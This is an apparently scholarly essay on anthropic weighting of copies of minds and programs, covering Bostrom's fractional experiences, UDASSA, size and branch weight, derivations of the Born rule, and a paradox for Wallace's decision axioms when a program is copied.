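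The Ebborian Po'mi asks exactly when one consciousness becomes two. For many picoseconds, the charges in the two halves are close enough to affect each other, so the halves are not quite one computation but not yet two. De'da replies that the question is meaningless, because no experiment or experience depends on the answer. Yu'el then describes a case in which the answer might matter. Someone anaesthetises an Ebborian, tosses a coin and splits the sleeper only if the coin lands heads. If the Ebborian should expect heads with probability 2/3, what it should anticipate depends on what counts as a completed split. De'da maintains that the probability is 1/2, even if heads meant a split into 512 parts.

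*How many people am I?*, an online essay prompted by the story, describes two conflicting intuitions. An Ebborian seems to be one person, however thick its brain is, so dividing would double the amount of experience. But the amount of experience doesn't seem to jump at any moment during the division, which suggests that it was proportional to thickness all along. In that case, the total stays the same and each new sheet has half.

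Yu'el finds a problem with counting sheets. Suppose an Ebborian splits into 500,000 thin sheets that wake in green rooms and 3 much thicker ones that wake in red rooms. Surgeons later fuse all the green-room sheets into one brain and all the red-room sheets into another. If each sheet counts equally, the Ebborian should be almost certain (500,000/500,003) of waking in a green room, and therefore of becoming part of the green survivor. But counting the two survivors gives green a probability of 1/2. An Ebborian could apparently become nearly certain of winning a lottery by arranging to be split many times if it wins and fused again afterwards. Weighting by thickness prevents this. If the green-room sheets together have half the original thickness, green has a weight of 1/2 both before and after the fusion.

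The essay also gives a physical reason to count one person per brain. The author imagines mapping half of each brain cell and half of each connection onto one network, and the other halves onto a second. Each network contains the full pattern of the author's thoughts, but diffusion soon erases any difference between them. Separate copies that came to differ, by contrast, would go on to say and do different things. The author is inclined, without much confidence, to identify a person with the causal system rather than the pattern.

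### Bostrom's fractional experiences

Nick Bostrom develops a similar causal idea in detail in *Quantity of Experience* (2006). He argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) rather than sharing one (Unification). One of his reasons is that copying a brain in severe pain seems to add to the suffering in the world. He then assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences, and asks when a second experience appears as one computer becomes two.

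His computer consists of copper wires and runs a mind together with its simulated surroundings. For a single wire, the steps are as follows.

1. Signals pass along the wire as usual.
2. An engineer imagines a plane running lengthwise through the wire. No current crosses it.
3. The engineer inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. The engineer cuts through the insulation and moves the halves far apart, adjusting the power supply so that each computer has the original current and voltage.

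The engineer does the same to every memory register and logic gate. Bostrom concludes that the second experience appears at step 3, because imagining a plane can't create an experience and step 4 only moves apart two systems that already work independently. Step 3 puts the insulation in place, so that each half of the wire responds only to its own inputs. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half, current would have flowed around it through the lower half. On this account, the number of experiences rises from one to two while the amount of copper stays the same.

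Step 3 can happen gradually, with the engineer insulating one component at a time. Doubling a single logic gate doesn't double any experience, because one gate does too little. As the separate stretches of circuit grow, fragments of the experience begin to occur twice. This isn't especially puzzling, because each of those fragments is fully duplicated.

The engineer could instead insert a very thin, leaky sheet everywhere and slowly thicken it. Bostrom models the leak as a device that lets a signal across with probability p. There is one computer when p = 1 and two when p = 0. For values in between, it is possible that no signal crosses during a run, just by chance, although many could have. It is unclear whether the two halves then run the program separately or only appear to.

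Bostrom shows that a single computer with unreliable parts raises the same difficulty. Suppose each logic gate has a 99% chance of giving the right output, and in a run of a thousand gate operations every output is right, which has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. Perfectly reliable gates would have produced an experience, but gates with random outputs would have gone through the same states only by coincidence, without running a program. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability. He suggests its quantity declines smoothly as reliability falls, so that a system might have 0.85 of an experience that feels no different from a whole one. A partly separated pair of computers might have 1.78. He allows that one could call such cases indeterminate instead, but thinks fractions would then be a useful way to sharpen the concept.

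Like branch weight, Bostrom's quantity doesn't affect how an experience feels. But it depends on how reliable the parts are and how independently they work, and he gives no formula for it. Two ordinary machines on the same desk are reliable and fully separate, so in his theory each has one experience, however thick its wires are. His theory therefore agrees with equal counting for everyday copying.

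### Weight as ease of description

UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption") weights instances by how easy they are to describe. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the theory on an internet mailing list, and Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. By then Dai had abandoned it for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy instead of first working out which instance it is.

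The universal distribution, from the theory of computation, assigns a measure to each string of bits. As Hal Finney explains in *Summary of UDASSA*, this measure is the probability that a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer, outputs the string when given a random program. If fair coin tosses determine the program, any particular program of n bits has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so a short program is much more likely than a long one. The self-selection assumption is that one should expect to have a given experience in proportion to the measure of the string that describes it.

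Defenders usually assume that the shortest program for an experience has two parts. The first describes a universe and its laws, and the second, which we can call a locator, says where in that universe to find the experience. The weight of an instance i is the sum over all the programs that locate it:

$$W(i)=\sum_{p\ \text{locates}\ i}2^{-|p|}$$

where |p| is the length of the program in bits. Instances in the same universe share the first part, so the locators determine their relative weights. Two copies with equally short locators have equal weights, as under equal counting. If one needs three more bits than the other, it has an eighth of the weight.

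These unequal weights solve Weatherson's problem about Morgan's endless series of duplicates, because 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to one. Any scheme in which later duplicates need ever longer locators also solves it.

The drawback is that trivial facts can change an agent's weight. Suppose a million identical instances run on numbered machines, and the locator gives the machine's number. A code that uses twenty bits for every number treats them all alike, but one that uses fewer bits for small numbers heavily favours machine 1. The choice of abstract computer determines which codes take few bits to implement, and the theory doesn't specify that choice. Switching from one computer to another changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for predicting a long series of observations, but a difference of only ten bits changes the relative weights of two copies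 by a factor of about a thousand.

### The two-atom-thick computer

Consider a computer one atom thick, with a locator of k bits that picks out its single layer. Its weight is proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. A similar computer two atoms thick has two layers, each of which could run the program alone. There is one k-bit locator for each layer, and both lead to the same experience, so its weight is

$$2^{-k}+2^{-k}=2\times 2^{-k}$$

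The thicker computer therefore has twice the weight. If someone separates its layers, each becomes a computer with weight 2⁻ᵏ, and the total is unchanged. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (Christiano, 2011) describes the same result in terms of complexity. The number of copies doubles, at least under certain circumstances, but each becomes harder to specify, and the two effects cancel.

Size weight has the advantage that nobody has to say when the split happens. On Bostrom's account, an engineer who separates the layers creates something of moral importance, so it matters exactly what counts as separation. The two thin computers might still touch, or they might compare memories every second and shut down if they differ. Bostrom can call such cases intermediate, but he must then say how intermediate they are. Under size weight, the total weight depends only on the amount of matter, which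 doesn't change when the engineer inserts the insulation.

It is still hard to believe that a program running on wires twice as thick is happening twice as much. Suppose an agent on a two-atom-thick computer has to choose between moving to a one-atom-thick computer and letting a coin toss decide whether the operator shuts it down. Each option halves the agent's expected weight, so an agent that cares in proportion to weight should be indifferent between them, even though it wouldn't notice the move and the coin toss might end its life. A defender can reply that how much an agent cares about a copy need not match UDASSA's measure exactly. But then the agent can no longer use the measure to decide what to do, which was much of the reason for wanting one.

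The factor of two also faces an objection from within the theory, because it depends on a locator that works like a map reference and picks out a particular piece of matter. A locator could instead find the computer at an earlier time and contain instructions for following it. Suppose a two-atom-thick computer will lose a layer if a coin lands heads and keep both if it lands tails. With map references, the agent should afterwards give tails odds of 2 to 1, because twice as many locators find it after tails. A locator that tracks the computer needs the same instructions either way, so the odds are even and thickness no longer matters.

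Tracking programs also change the result of ordinary copying. Each time a computation divides, the tracking program needs one more bit to specify which successor to follow. In the two-stage copying of the first section, it needs one extra bit to follow machine 1 and two to follow machine 2 or machine 3. The weights are in the ratio 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/4, as under inherited weight. Another kind of locator might list all the machines running the program and pick one by its position in the list. If every position takes the same number of bits to specify, the machines get equal weight, as under equal counting.

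UDASSA therefore doesn't determine whether to use size weight, inherited weight or equal counting until someone shows which kind of locator is shortest. All locators contribute to the sum, but the short ones dominate. If tracking instructions add twenty bits to a map reference, each tracking program contributes only about a millionth as much as the map reference, and the objection fails. The objection succeeds if tracking programs are about as short as map references. No algorithm can compute the universal distribution exactly, and people who guess informally which programs are short will tend to favour the rule they already find natural.

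### From short programs to the Born rule

The connection with branches is closer here than in any purely physical account of size. Christiano thinks that the same prior should in principle tell us how to weight quantum worlds, and that it may account for the Born probabilities. In a quantum universe, a locator must include a procedure for getting from the universal state to one particular branch. A simple procedure is to use random bits to select a branch with a probability equal to its squared amplitude. Selecting a branch of weight 1/8 then takes three bits, and three bits multiply a program's probability by 2⁻³, or 1/8. In general, a branch of weight w costs about log₂(1/w) bits, and

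$$2^{-\log_2(1/w)}=w$$

so the branch contributes its own weight to the measure of everyone in it.

This works only because the procedure uses squared amplitudes. A rival procedure could select branches in proportion to the plain size of the amplitude. Defenders of UDASSA argue that the rival is more complicated. As a state evolves, its squared amplitudes always add up to one, but the plain sizes add up to √2 for Alice's two branches and to 32 after ten such measurements. The rival procedure would have to correct for this at every step, and in an infinite universe the total might be infinite. Laboratory evidence also favours squaring, since typical observers selected by the rival procedure would not see the frequencies that physicists record.

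This result is weaker than the one Deutsch and Wallace claim. It makes the squaring rule part of the simplest description of what we observe, like the laws of physics, but doesn't establish that a rational agent must follow the rule. Randall's doctoral thesis (2014), which applies the same theory of probability to self-location, also offers no new proof of the Born rule. Randall relies on Gleason's theorem, which singles out squared amplitude if the probability of a result doesn't depend on what else one measures alongside it. He argues that this condition is harmless within the algorithmic approach.

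When branch and copy weights are combined, an instance with a k-bit locator inside a branch of weight w has a weight proportional to w × 2⁻ᵏ. If several copies on that branch are equally easy to locate, each gets the full w, as in Sebens and Carroll's combined rule. UDASSA extends this rule to copies that differ in size or ease of description, a case Strong ESP leaves open.

### Splitting a computer and building another

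Duplicating a program usually adds matter, because the copy is loaded onto a second machine, but slicing one machine into two does not. The table gives the weight of a two-atom-thick computer before and after three changes, counting one atomic layer as one unit of size.

| Change | Equal counting | Inherited weight | Size weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone slices it into two thin computers | 1 becomes 1 + 1 | 1 becomes 1/2 + 1/2 | 2 becomes 1 + 1 |
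| An operator copies the program onto a second, equally thick computer | 1 becomes 1 + 1 | 1 becomes 1/2 + 1/2 | 2 becomes 2 + 2 |
| Someone removes one layer | 1 stays 1 | 1 stays 1 | 2 becomes 1 |

Size weight resembles branch weight only in the first row, where successors divide a fixed total. In the second row, the total doubles and the original loses nothing. If all three machines in the two-stage copying are alike, each instance has a share of 1/3. If machine 1 is twice as thick as the others, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Inherited weight gives the same shares, but there they depend on the order of copying, while here they depend on the hardware.

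Even in the first row, thickness behaves like squared amplitude, not amplitude. In Yudkowsky's story, the whole planet of Ebbore also divides along a fourth dimension, and the probability of finding oneself on one side is proportional to the square of that side's thickness. Suppose a world three units thick splits into sides of two and one. The squares are 4 and 1, so the probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. If the thicker side then splits evenly, the three equally thick sides have probabilities of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. A single three-way split would have given each of them 1/3. Quantum amplitudes avoid this conflict because, when a branch divides, the squares of the new amplitudes add up to the square of the original. When ordinary matter divides, the thicknesses themselves add up to the original thickness, so a conserved size weight can't involve squaring.

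Thickness is also only one measure of size. One machine might have twice the copper of another but half the current, or fewer atoms but more energy. Everettians can use amplitude, which the physics already contains and conserves, but for hardware someone has to decide which quantity matters. Moving a program from an old chip to a smaller, more efficient one could also reduce the program's weight without changing any of its computations.

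One way to avoid this is to measure the computation instead of the material. In *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, Jacques Mallah (2008) proposes that the probability of an observation is proportional to its "measure", meaning the amount of consciousness that has that observation. He assumes that consciousness depends on which computations a system carries out, so the natural way to find the measure is to count how many times the system implements each one. If two computer brains run the same computation and a third runs a different one, the probability of being one of the identical pair is 2/3.

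Mallah applies the same test to quantum mechanics. By this test, many-worlds is false unless the correct way of counting computations in the universal state yields the Born rule. He admits that nobody knows exactly how to count them. The count is also uncertain for the two-atom-thick computer. If each layer implements the program separately, Mallah's measure agrees with size weight. If implementations must be independent in Bostrom's sense, there is only one until someone inserts the insulation between the layers.

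### Paying to thicken a lucky copy's machine

The philosopher David Albert proposed the fatness rule as a mock alternative to the Born rule. Wallace states it as a probability proportional to branch weight multiplied by the agent's mass. Its joking rationale is that there is more of the agent in branches where she is fatter. Suppose Alice weighs 60 kilograms and measures a particle with equal weights for up and down. If she will gain 30 kilograms in the up branch and none in the down branch, the fatness rule makes the probability of up 90/150, or 0.6. A bet that wins five dollars on up and loses five on down then has an expected value of one dollar, compared with zero under the Born rule.

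Alice doesn't care about dieting for its own sake. But before the measurement, she wants her successors to gain weight if they are fortunate and lose it if they aren't. Her successors don't share this wish once they know the result, so Wallace points out that she would have a reason to hire "minders" to force diets on them. His axiom of diachronic consistency rules out this kind of constant conflict as fatal to rational action.

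A program that weights its copies by size has a similar incentive to change the thickness of the machines they run on. Suppose an operator will copy it onto two equally thick machines and then shut down the original. The copy on machine 1 will get interesting work, worth 12 to it, and the copy on machine 2 will get dull work, worth 4. If the program values its future at the size-weighted average, it gets (12 + 4)/2 = 8. Doubling the thickness of machine 1 raises the average to (24 + 4)/3, or about 9.3, so the program should be willing to give up as much as 1.3 in value for the extra hardware. It should give up the same amount to halve the thickness of machine 2, since (12 + 2)/1.5 is also about 9.3.

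Neither successor would pay for these changes once it knew which machine it was on. The work on machine 1 is worth 12 to the instance that does it, however thick the circuits are. Wallace could dismiss his puzzle about a detector for branch weight on the ground that nobody could build one. A defender of size weight can't give that answer, because an operator can measure and alter circuit thickness with ordinary tools. The program's earlier and later selves disagree about a quantity that both can measure. Such conflicts needn't be as pervasive as Wallace's, since operators can leave a program uncopied for years, but the rule still creates one every time the program is copied.

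Mallah thinks the fatness rule doesn't threaten rational action. If fatness increased the amount of consciousness, Alice's successors would want it for the same reason she did. A person who disliked being fat would still choose to stay fat after the measurement, because it would mean more life of a kind worth living. Nobody's desires would change, so minders would be unnecessary.

That reply works for an agent that maximizes a total rather than an average. Weighted by size, the two instances in the example have a total value of 16. Thickening machine 1 raises the total to 28, and the instance on machine 1 would agree that its own good counts for twice as much. Thinning machine 2 lowers the total to 14, so the program no longer has a reason to shrink its less fortunate copy. This removes the conflict, but the program must now regard doubling the thickness of its wires as just as good as doubling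 the value of its work. If thickness had no effect on the amount of consciousness, the program would be wasting the resources it spent on thickening its wires.

For branches, there is no need to choose between the average and the total. The total weight is fixed, so whatever raises one raises the other. Mallah argues that Wallace's diachronic consistency makes sense only if the measure of consciousness is conserved in the same way. He thinks assuming this comes close to assuming the Born rule, since squared amplitude is one of the few conserved quantities available.

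Mallah gives the example of Bob, who can either inherit $1 million or split into two identical copies who inherit $500,000 each. Each copy would rather have the million, but Mallah thinks Bob may reasonably choose to split because there would then be twice as much of him. If, for instance, the value of a life is the square root of its wealth in dollars, one millionaire has a value of 1,000 and the two copies have a total value of about 1,414.

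Bob's choice conflicts with indifference to being copied when every copy gets the same reward. If he were indifferent, splitting into two people with $500,000 each would be as good as being one person with $500,000, so he would take the million. His choice doesn't strictly violate diachronic consistency, because that axiom compares two ways of continuing after the same first act, and once Bob has split, neither copy can choose the million.

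## The view that identical copies add nothing

Thick wires make it hard to say how much of a program is running. One response is that there is no such amount. On this view, a program in a given state either runs or doesn't, and another identical copy changes neither what an agent should expect nor how much good or harm there is in the world.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that identical copies add nothing in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview. Two servers running the same program in different rooms look like two copies. Suppose someone moves them into one room, then replaces them with a single computer that computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. At some point it becomes unclear whether there are two copies or one, and Kosoy concludes that there is no such thing as the number of copies. The same puzzle arises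 if someone cuts every domino in half in a computer built out of dominoes, or switches to a thicker pencil when working through a program by hand.

This conclusion is stronger than the examples require. Hills also run into one another, yet one landscape can clearly have more hills than another. But one can also reach the same view without relying on unclear cases. Zuboff (1990) imagines a mad scientist who feeds exactly the same stimulation to your brain and to a duplicate, and asks what we should then believe about the subjects and their experience. Someone who thinks the two brains share one experience will conclude that the second brain adds nothing, even if it is clear how many brains there are. Bostrom, as we saw, thinks there are two experiences.

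This view discounts only identical copies. If one instance sees a red room and another a green one, Kosoy counts them as two copies. The program discussed earlier could reserve five hours for instance 1 or four hours each for instances 2 and 3. If instances 2 and 3 would receive the same inputs throughout, someone who ignores identical copies would compare five hours of experience with four and reserve time for instance 1, whereas equal counting favoured instances 2 and 3. However, a single difference in clock readings would make instances 2 and 3 distinct, and the four hours would count as eight. To avoid such jumps, a defender of the view would have to say that nearly identical copies add only a little, and so would need some measure of how similar they are.

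### A lever at the bottom of a hole

In *Duplication versus probability* (2018), Stuart Armstrong argues that being duplicated differs from facing a gamble. In his example, a messenger with an urgent message for a general falls into a deep hole. The messenger can pull a lever that will create a duplicate of him outside, or break the lever open and try to climb out on its wiring, which has a 50% chance of working. If the message matters most, he should pull the lever, because the duplicate will certainly deliver it.

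If duplication were a 50% chance of being outside, the two options would be equally good. Armstrong adds that the messenger's choice would then violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that anyone who prefers being outside to being inside must also prefer being outside for certain to an even gamble between the two. But the messenger is just as happy to have one self in each place as to be outside for certain.

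Armstrong thinks it is meaningless to ask where the messenger should expect to end up after pulling the lever, since everything is known in advance and nothing is random. Keeping one's eyes closed for ten seconds doesn't make the question meaningful, because both messengers then have the same thoughts and evidence, and Armstrong regards them as one agent for all practical purposes. Suppose the lever creates one copy and then, five seconds later, a million. Someone who counts copies equally first has a credence of 1/2 in still being in the hole, which drops to about one in a million after five seconds, although no copy has noticed any change. Armstrong thinks cases like this cause trouble for any theory of the probability of being one copy or another.

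One reader replied that the drop is sensible. If every copy thinks "I am above", half of them are wrong in the first five seconds. Afterwards only about one in a million is wrong, so if each copy were paid for a correct answer, nearly all would be paid. This argument works if each payment counts separately, but it won't persuade a messenger who cares only about the message, or anyone who thinks that a million identical successes are no better than one.

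Armstrong admits that many-worlds quantum mechanics "still remains a great puzzle" for him. In his view, duplication isn't probability, and attaching branch weights doesn't seem to change that, because nobody can observe a uniform change in weight. Yet chairs are stable and people don't tunnel through walls, which fits the assumption that weight is a probability. Armstrong has therefore become less confident in many-worlds and more inclined towards alternatives such as the transactional interpretation.

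The weak point is the claim that branching is no different from ordinary duplication. One critic objected that Armstrong had said nothing about the distinction between duplicates within a universe and duplicates across universes, and the lever example shows why this distinction matters. In a quantum version, the messenger would be outside on one branch and in the hole on another, each with weight 1/2. There would then be two generals, and one of them would never get the message. The original story has only one general, so one delivery is enough. The example shows that copies in the same world can achieve a shared goal between them, but not that extra copies add nothing, since someone who counts copies equally would also pull the lever.

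### What happens to the derivations of the Born rule

A more detailed argument for the same tension concerns how derivations of the Born rule treat duplicates. It begins with three computers running the same conscious state. Event A will give two of them a reward, and event B will give it to only one. On Elga's view, each instance should assign a probability of 2/3 to getting the reward under A and 1/3 under B, so each should hope for A. Someone who ignores identical copies must value A and B equally, as long as the two winners under A stay identical to each other and the two losers under B do too. To resist Elga's reasoning, this person has to deny that an instance can sensibly wonder which of several identical instances it is.

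Sebens and Carroll's derivation requires Alice's successors to be uncertain, before they see the result, about which branch they are in. If they have nothing to be uncertain about, the derivation can't start. Vaidman's sleeper faces the same difficulty until something in the room makes the two experiences differ.

One could try to repair the derivation by choosing a slightly later moment. Suppose Alice's display shows a different pattern for each outcome, and she takes a while to interpret it. Her successors now have different experiences, so even someone who thinks identical copies add nothing can accept that there are two of them, each unsure what her pattern means. But the Epistemic Separability Principle is now harder to defend, because part of its appeal was that branches seemed to have no definite number. Distinct conscious states look easier to count, and counting them need not give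 the Born rule.

The argument then turns to Deutsch, whose reasoning can be repeated without any quantum mechanics. Suppose twelve computers are running the same conscious state. As in the quantum case, Deutsch's assumptions imply that if equal groups of computers receive different rewards, the prospect is worth the average reward. Now suppose eight computers receive x₁ and four receive x₂, and call the value of this prospect U. A side game like Deutsch's, in which four of the eight gain y and the other four lose y, is worth nothing to any of them beforehand and so should leave the value unchanged:

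$$U(x_1,x_2)=\frac{(x_1+y)+(x_1-y)+x_2}{3}=\tfrac23x_1+\tfrac13x_2$$

If the only reward is x, giving it to eight computers is worth 2x/3, while giving it to six is worth x/2. Someone who ignores identical copies must value the two cases equally, and so must reject the step with the side game, which turns two distinct experiences into three. It would then be odd for them to accept the same step when Deutsch applies it to branches.

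That last inference is less secure than the one about Sebens and Carroll. In the classical version, 2/3 is a proportion of computers, which this person thinks is irrelevant, whereas in the quantum version it is a branch weight, which comes from the physics and not from counting copies. This person can consistently deny that eight identical computers matter more than six and still care about distinct successors in proportion to their weight. The analogy is a problem for people who value every distinct experience equally, or who think weight matters only because it is something like a number of copies.

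Mallah's proposal is more directly vulnerable to the argument, because he hopes to derive the Born rule by counting how often the universal state implements each computation. The argument doesn't affect Everett's own derivation or those based on Gleason's theorem, which only identify a suitable measure on branches. But these derivations assume that there should be a probability measure. Greaves's fallback is also unaffected, since she treats caring about branches in proportion to their weight as basic.

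A believer in many-worlds who ignores identical copies might hope to derive the Born rule by showing that most distinct conscious states in the universe remember results that fit it, but nobody has shown this. Counting one distinct record for each sequence of results fails for the same reason as branch counting. The true count is more complicated, because other branching events also affect an observer's brain. The usual conditions on a measure don't help, because they require a branch's share to stay the same when it divides further, but division can increase the number of distinct experiences.

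One could also reverse the argument and treat every successful test of the Born rule as evidence that identical copies do add something. Physics experiments would then settle an ethical question, which would be surprising. This argument would require independent confidence in many-worlds, and it would fail if any derivation of the Born rule that avoids counting copies is adequate.

### Which computations run, and on which branches

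Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), build indifference to the number of copies into a mathematical theory of agents. An agent that knows its own program asks whether the universe runs that program with a particular input, such as the sight of a red room. To find out, the agent supposes first that its program responds to a red room by raising the left hand, and then that it responds by raising the right. If the physical universe would differ between the two cases, it is running the program with that input. The test gives the same answer whether the universe contains one such copy or eighty.

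What the agent values also depends only on which computations run. In Kosoy and Appel's original version, a selfish agent does as well as its best-off copy. If one copy of a program does work worth 12 and another does work worth 4, the program values its future at 12, however thick either machine is. This version also has the awkward consequence that a selfish agent can never regard an extra copy as bad, even one that suffers. A 2025 revision of the theory removes the restriction that causes this.

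In her 2022 interview, Kosoy said she expected the theory to imply a single quantum world, except during exotic experiments that reverse decoherence. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) worked out the details and reached a different conclusion. It models an agent with a memory tape in a quantum environment without collapse. The agent assumes the results for each measurable quantity follow the Born rule, but nothing about how the results for different quantities are correlated. The agent then asks which versions of itself, with which memories, the universe runs.

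Several versions of the agent with different memories can exist together, as in many-worlds. But Kosoy explains in a later review of the work that only some branches contain a running version, and that a probability distribution governs which ones do. Versions whose observations have a very low Born probability almost certainly don't run. If decoherence occurs as usual, any statistical test a running version carries out will confirm the Born rule in the long run.

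Branch weight therefore affects whether a version of the agent runs, not how much it runs. This is an alternative to treating weight as a number of copies, and it shows that one can ignore identical copies and still have a quantum theory with several branches. The theory assumes the Born rule, so it doesn't solve the problem of deriving it.

The agreement with the Born rule is also only approximate. Even for a measurement on a single two-state system, the theory can differ from the Born rule on the probability that a version with a certain memory is absent. An agent that can always recover from its early results will eventually do about as well under either theory's best policy. But if the first result fixes the agent's whole future, the theory typically gives more weight than the Born rule does to the branches where the agent fares well. An agent like Alice, whose future depends on one measurement,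 might therefore value her prospects differently than an orthodox Everettian would.

### If every experience happens anyway

The main objection to ignoring identical copies concerns very large universes. Bostrom points out that if the universe is infinite, as cosmological evidence suggests, random processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. If another instance of the same pain adds nothing, nobody can add to the world's pain by hurting someone. Bostrom considers this a good reason to reject the view.

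Many-worlds leads to the same problem even without infinite space. If someone fills a computer's memory with a gigabyte of quantum random bits and runs the result as a program, every program of that size runs on some branch. The worry also applies to self-interest. Wei Dai observes in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* that if a surviving copy makes up for one's own death, we seem to have little reason to fear dying, because copies of us survive on other quantum branches.

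Kosoy and Appel's agents largely disregard hypotheses under which nearly every version of the agent exists "whatever you do". The agent's choice makes almost no difference under such a hypothesis, so other hypotheses determine what it does. This is a sensible way to act when one is unsure how large the universe is, but it offers little to someone who is already convinced that everything happens somewhere and wants to know why cruelty is still wrong.

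A better reply is that weight can matter where number does not. In a mailing-list discussion of Bostrom's paper, Bruno Marchal (2008) called the objection "wishful thinking". He argued that even if every experience occurs, some histories are rare and others common, and our actions can still affect which are rare and which are common. He conceded that one would first have to explain why bizarre histories are the rare ones. In the quantum case, amplitudes determine how rare or common a history is. A gigabyte is about eight billion bits, so the branch where any particular random gigabyte appears has a weight of about 2 to the power of minus eight billion. Deliberately hurting someone, by contrast, causes the same pain on branches with nearly all the weight.

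*Ethics in Many Worlds* illustrates what can go wrong if we value branches by their number rather than their weight. Suppose each world splits into ten every day, and you can book either five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days. If every future visitor counts equally, the later booking gives twenty billion hours of pleasure, and it would be right to postpone almost anything good. If we weight the hours instead, and the total weight stays constant, five hours today is still better than two hours later. A commenter on the essay suggested treating weight as a generalised count of experiences, and multiplying the value of each experience by its weight rather than by the number of people who have it.

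The essay questions whether weight can have this role, because nobody feels it, as Vaidman also says. Your branch today has far less weight than the one you were on yesterday, and it seems absurd that your welfare should matter far less today. But this needn't change any decision. Everything you can affect from your present branch has shrunk by the same factor, and the combined welfare of all the successors of the person you were yesterday still has yesterday's full weight. It is still odd that a quantity nobody can feel should matter morally, but no odder than probability mattering when we choose between risks.

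The reply works best for branches. Raising the weight of the branches where a simulated person is happy from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a difference, while running the same simulation twice in lockstep on one branch does not. An infinite classical universe has no amplitudes, so Marchal's distinction between rare and common histories needs some other measure. The natural choice is how often each experience occurs per unit of space, but a second identical copy raises that frequency, so using this measure to answer Bostrom makes the number of copies matter again.

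## What happens to Wallace's axioms when a program is copied

Greaves applies decision theory to an agent who knows that she will have several successors. She holds that Deutsch's and Wallace's axioms are just as reasonable for this agent as they are under uncertainty. Her definition of such cases doesn't mention amplitudes, so it seems to fit a program that an operator is about to copy. If the axioms hold for the program, they might determine how much it should care about each copy. But once the operator can copy the program twice, the axioms contradict each other.

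### The ten axioms for copies

In the translation below, an act is something an operator does to the machines, and a reward is something an instance values, such as computing time.

| Wallace's axiom | Counterpart for copies | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward availability | The operator can give any instance any reward | Yes |
| Branching availability | The operator can turn one instance into any whole number of instances | Only in this weaker form |
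| Erasure | The operator can delete every record of how an instance came by its reward | Yes, for digital records |
| Problem continuity | If an act is available, so are all sufficiently similar acts | Idle, since nobody can make 1.99 copies |
| Ordering | The program ranks the available acts consistently | Yes |
| Diachronic consistency | The program prefers now what all its instances will prefer later | In dispute |
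| Macrostate indifference | The program does not care about microscopic details of the chips | Yes |
| Branching indifference | The program does not care about being copied if every copy gets the same reward (copying indifference) | In dispute |
| State supervenience | The program's preferences depend only on the state in which an act leaves the machines | In dispute |
| Solution continuity | Very small changes to two acts do not reverse a preference between them | Idle for copying itself |

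The continuity axioms have only a small role in the quantum proof, so it hardly matters that they have none here. Losing branching availability matters more. A physicist can prepare a particle so that its branches have any weights that add up to one, but an operator can choose only how many copies to make.

Wallace also requires, outside the list of ten, that branches never merge, but copies of an agent can merge. In a thought experiment in Jones and Müller (2024), *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, a machine duplicates an agent called Freya, and one Freya wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. The machine then erases their memories of the rooms and merges them into one Freya. The argument below involves no merging, so we can suppose that operators never merge or delete instances.

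Copying indifference is narrower than branching indifference, the axiom it replaces. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), Mandolesi's earlier paper on the proof, points out that the axiom's formal statement does not mention branching. It makes an agent indifferent to any act that leaves her reward unchanged, and the proof also applies it to erasures. A program might reasonably care about being copied but not about having a log file deleted.

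State supervenience also loses part of its defence. Wallace imagines a sceptic who asks why a sequence of measurements should be equivalent to a single measurement with the same overall effect. He first suggests that the agent may spend her winnings only after a series of games, so only the final state matters to her. The same would be true of a program that uses its reward only after all the copying. But Wallace prefers a second answer, that branching has no definite structure below a certain fineness of grain, so there is no detailed order of branching to care about. Copying does have a definite order, and an operator can identify the machine each copy came from.

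### Two routes to the same three machines

Suppose an operator copies a program from machine 1 onto machine 3. The machines are the same model, and both instances receive the same inputs, so their memories still match. The operator then puts a third instance on machine 2, copying it from machine 1 on route A or from machine 3 on route B. Either way, the instances on machines 1 and 2 then get a reward, say an extra hour of computing time, and the instance on machine 3 gets nothing.

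The operator keeps no record of which route was taken. The two routes may still leave slightly different traces, such as in waste heat, but macrostate indifference requires the program to ignore those differences.

We can work out which route the program should prefer before any copying takes place by comparing both routes with a simpler plan, Stop, in which the operator makes no second copy and rewards only machine 1. At each step, we consider what an instance would want if it knew which machine it was on.

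1. Route A is as good as Stop. Machine 1's instance gets the reward under both plans, and on route A it has a copy that gets the reward too. By copying indifference, it doesn't care about the difference. Machine 3's instance gets nothing under either plan. Since neither instance has a preference, diachronic consistency implies that the original program has none.
2. Now take route B, but suppose the operator gives machine 2 nothing. Call this plan B⁻. Machine 3's instance gets nothing under Stop, and under B⁻ both it and its copy get nothing. The same two axioms make B⁻ as good as Stop.
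3. Route B differs from B⁻ only in that machine 2's instance gets the reward. If that instance matters at all, machine 3's instance will prefer B to B⁻ before the second copying, and machine 1's instance will not mind. By diachronic consistency, the original program prefers B too.
4. Routes A and B leave all three machines in the same state, with the same rewards. By state supervenience, they are equally good.

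With ∼ for "as good as" and ≺ for "worse than", the first three steps give

$$A\sim \text{Stop}\sim B^{-}\prec B$$

while the fourth gives A ∼ B. If the program ranks its options consistently at all, it has to give up copying indifference, diachronic consistency, state supervenience or the assumption that the instance on machine 2 matters.

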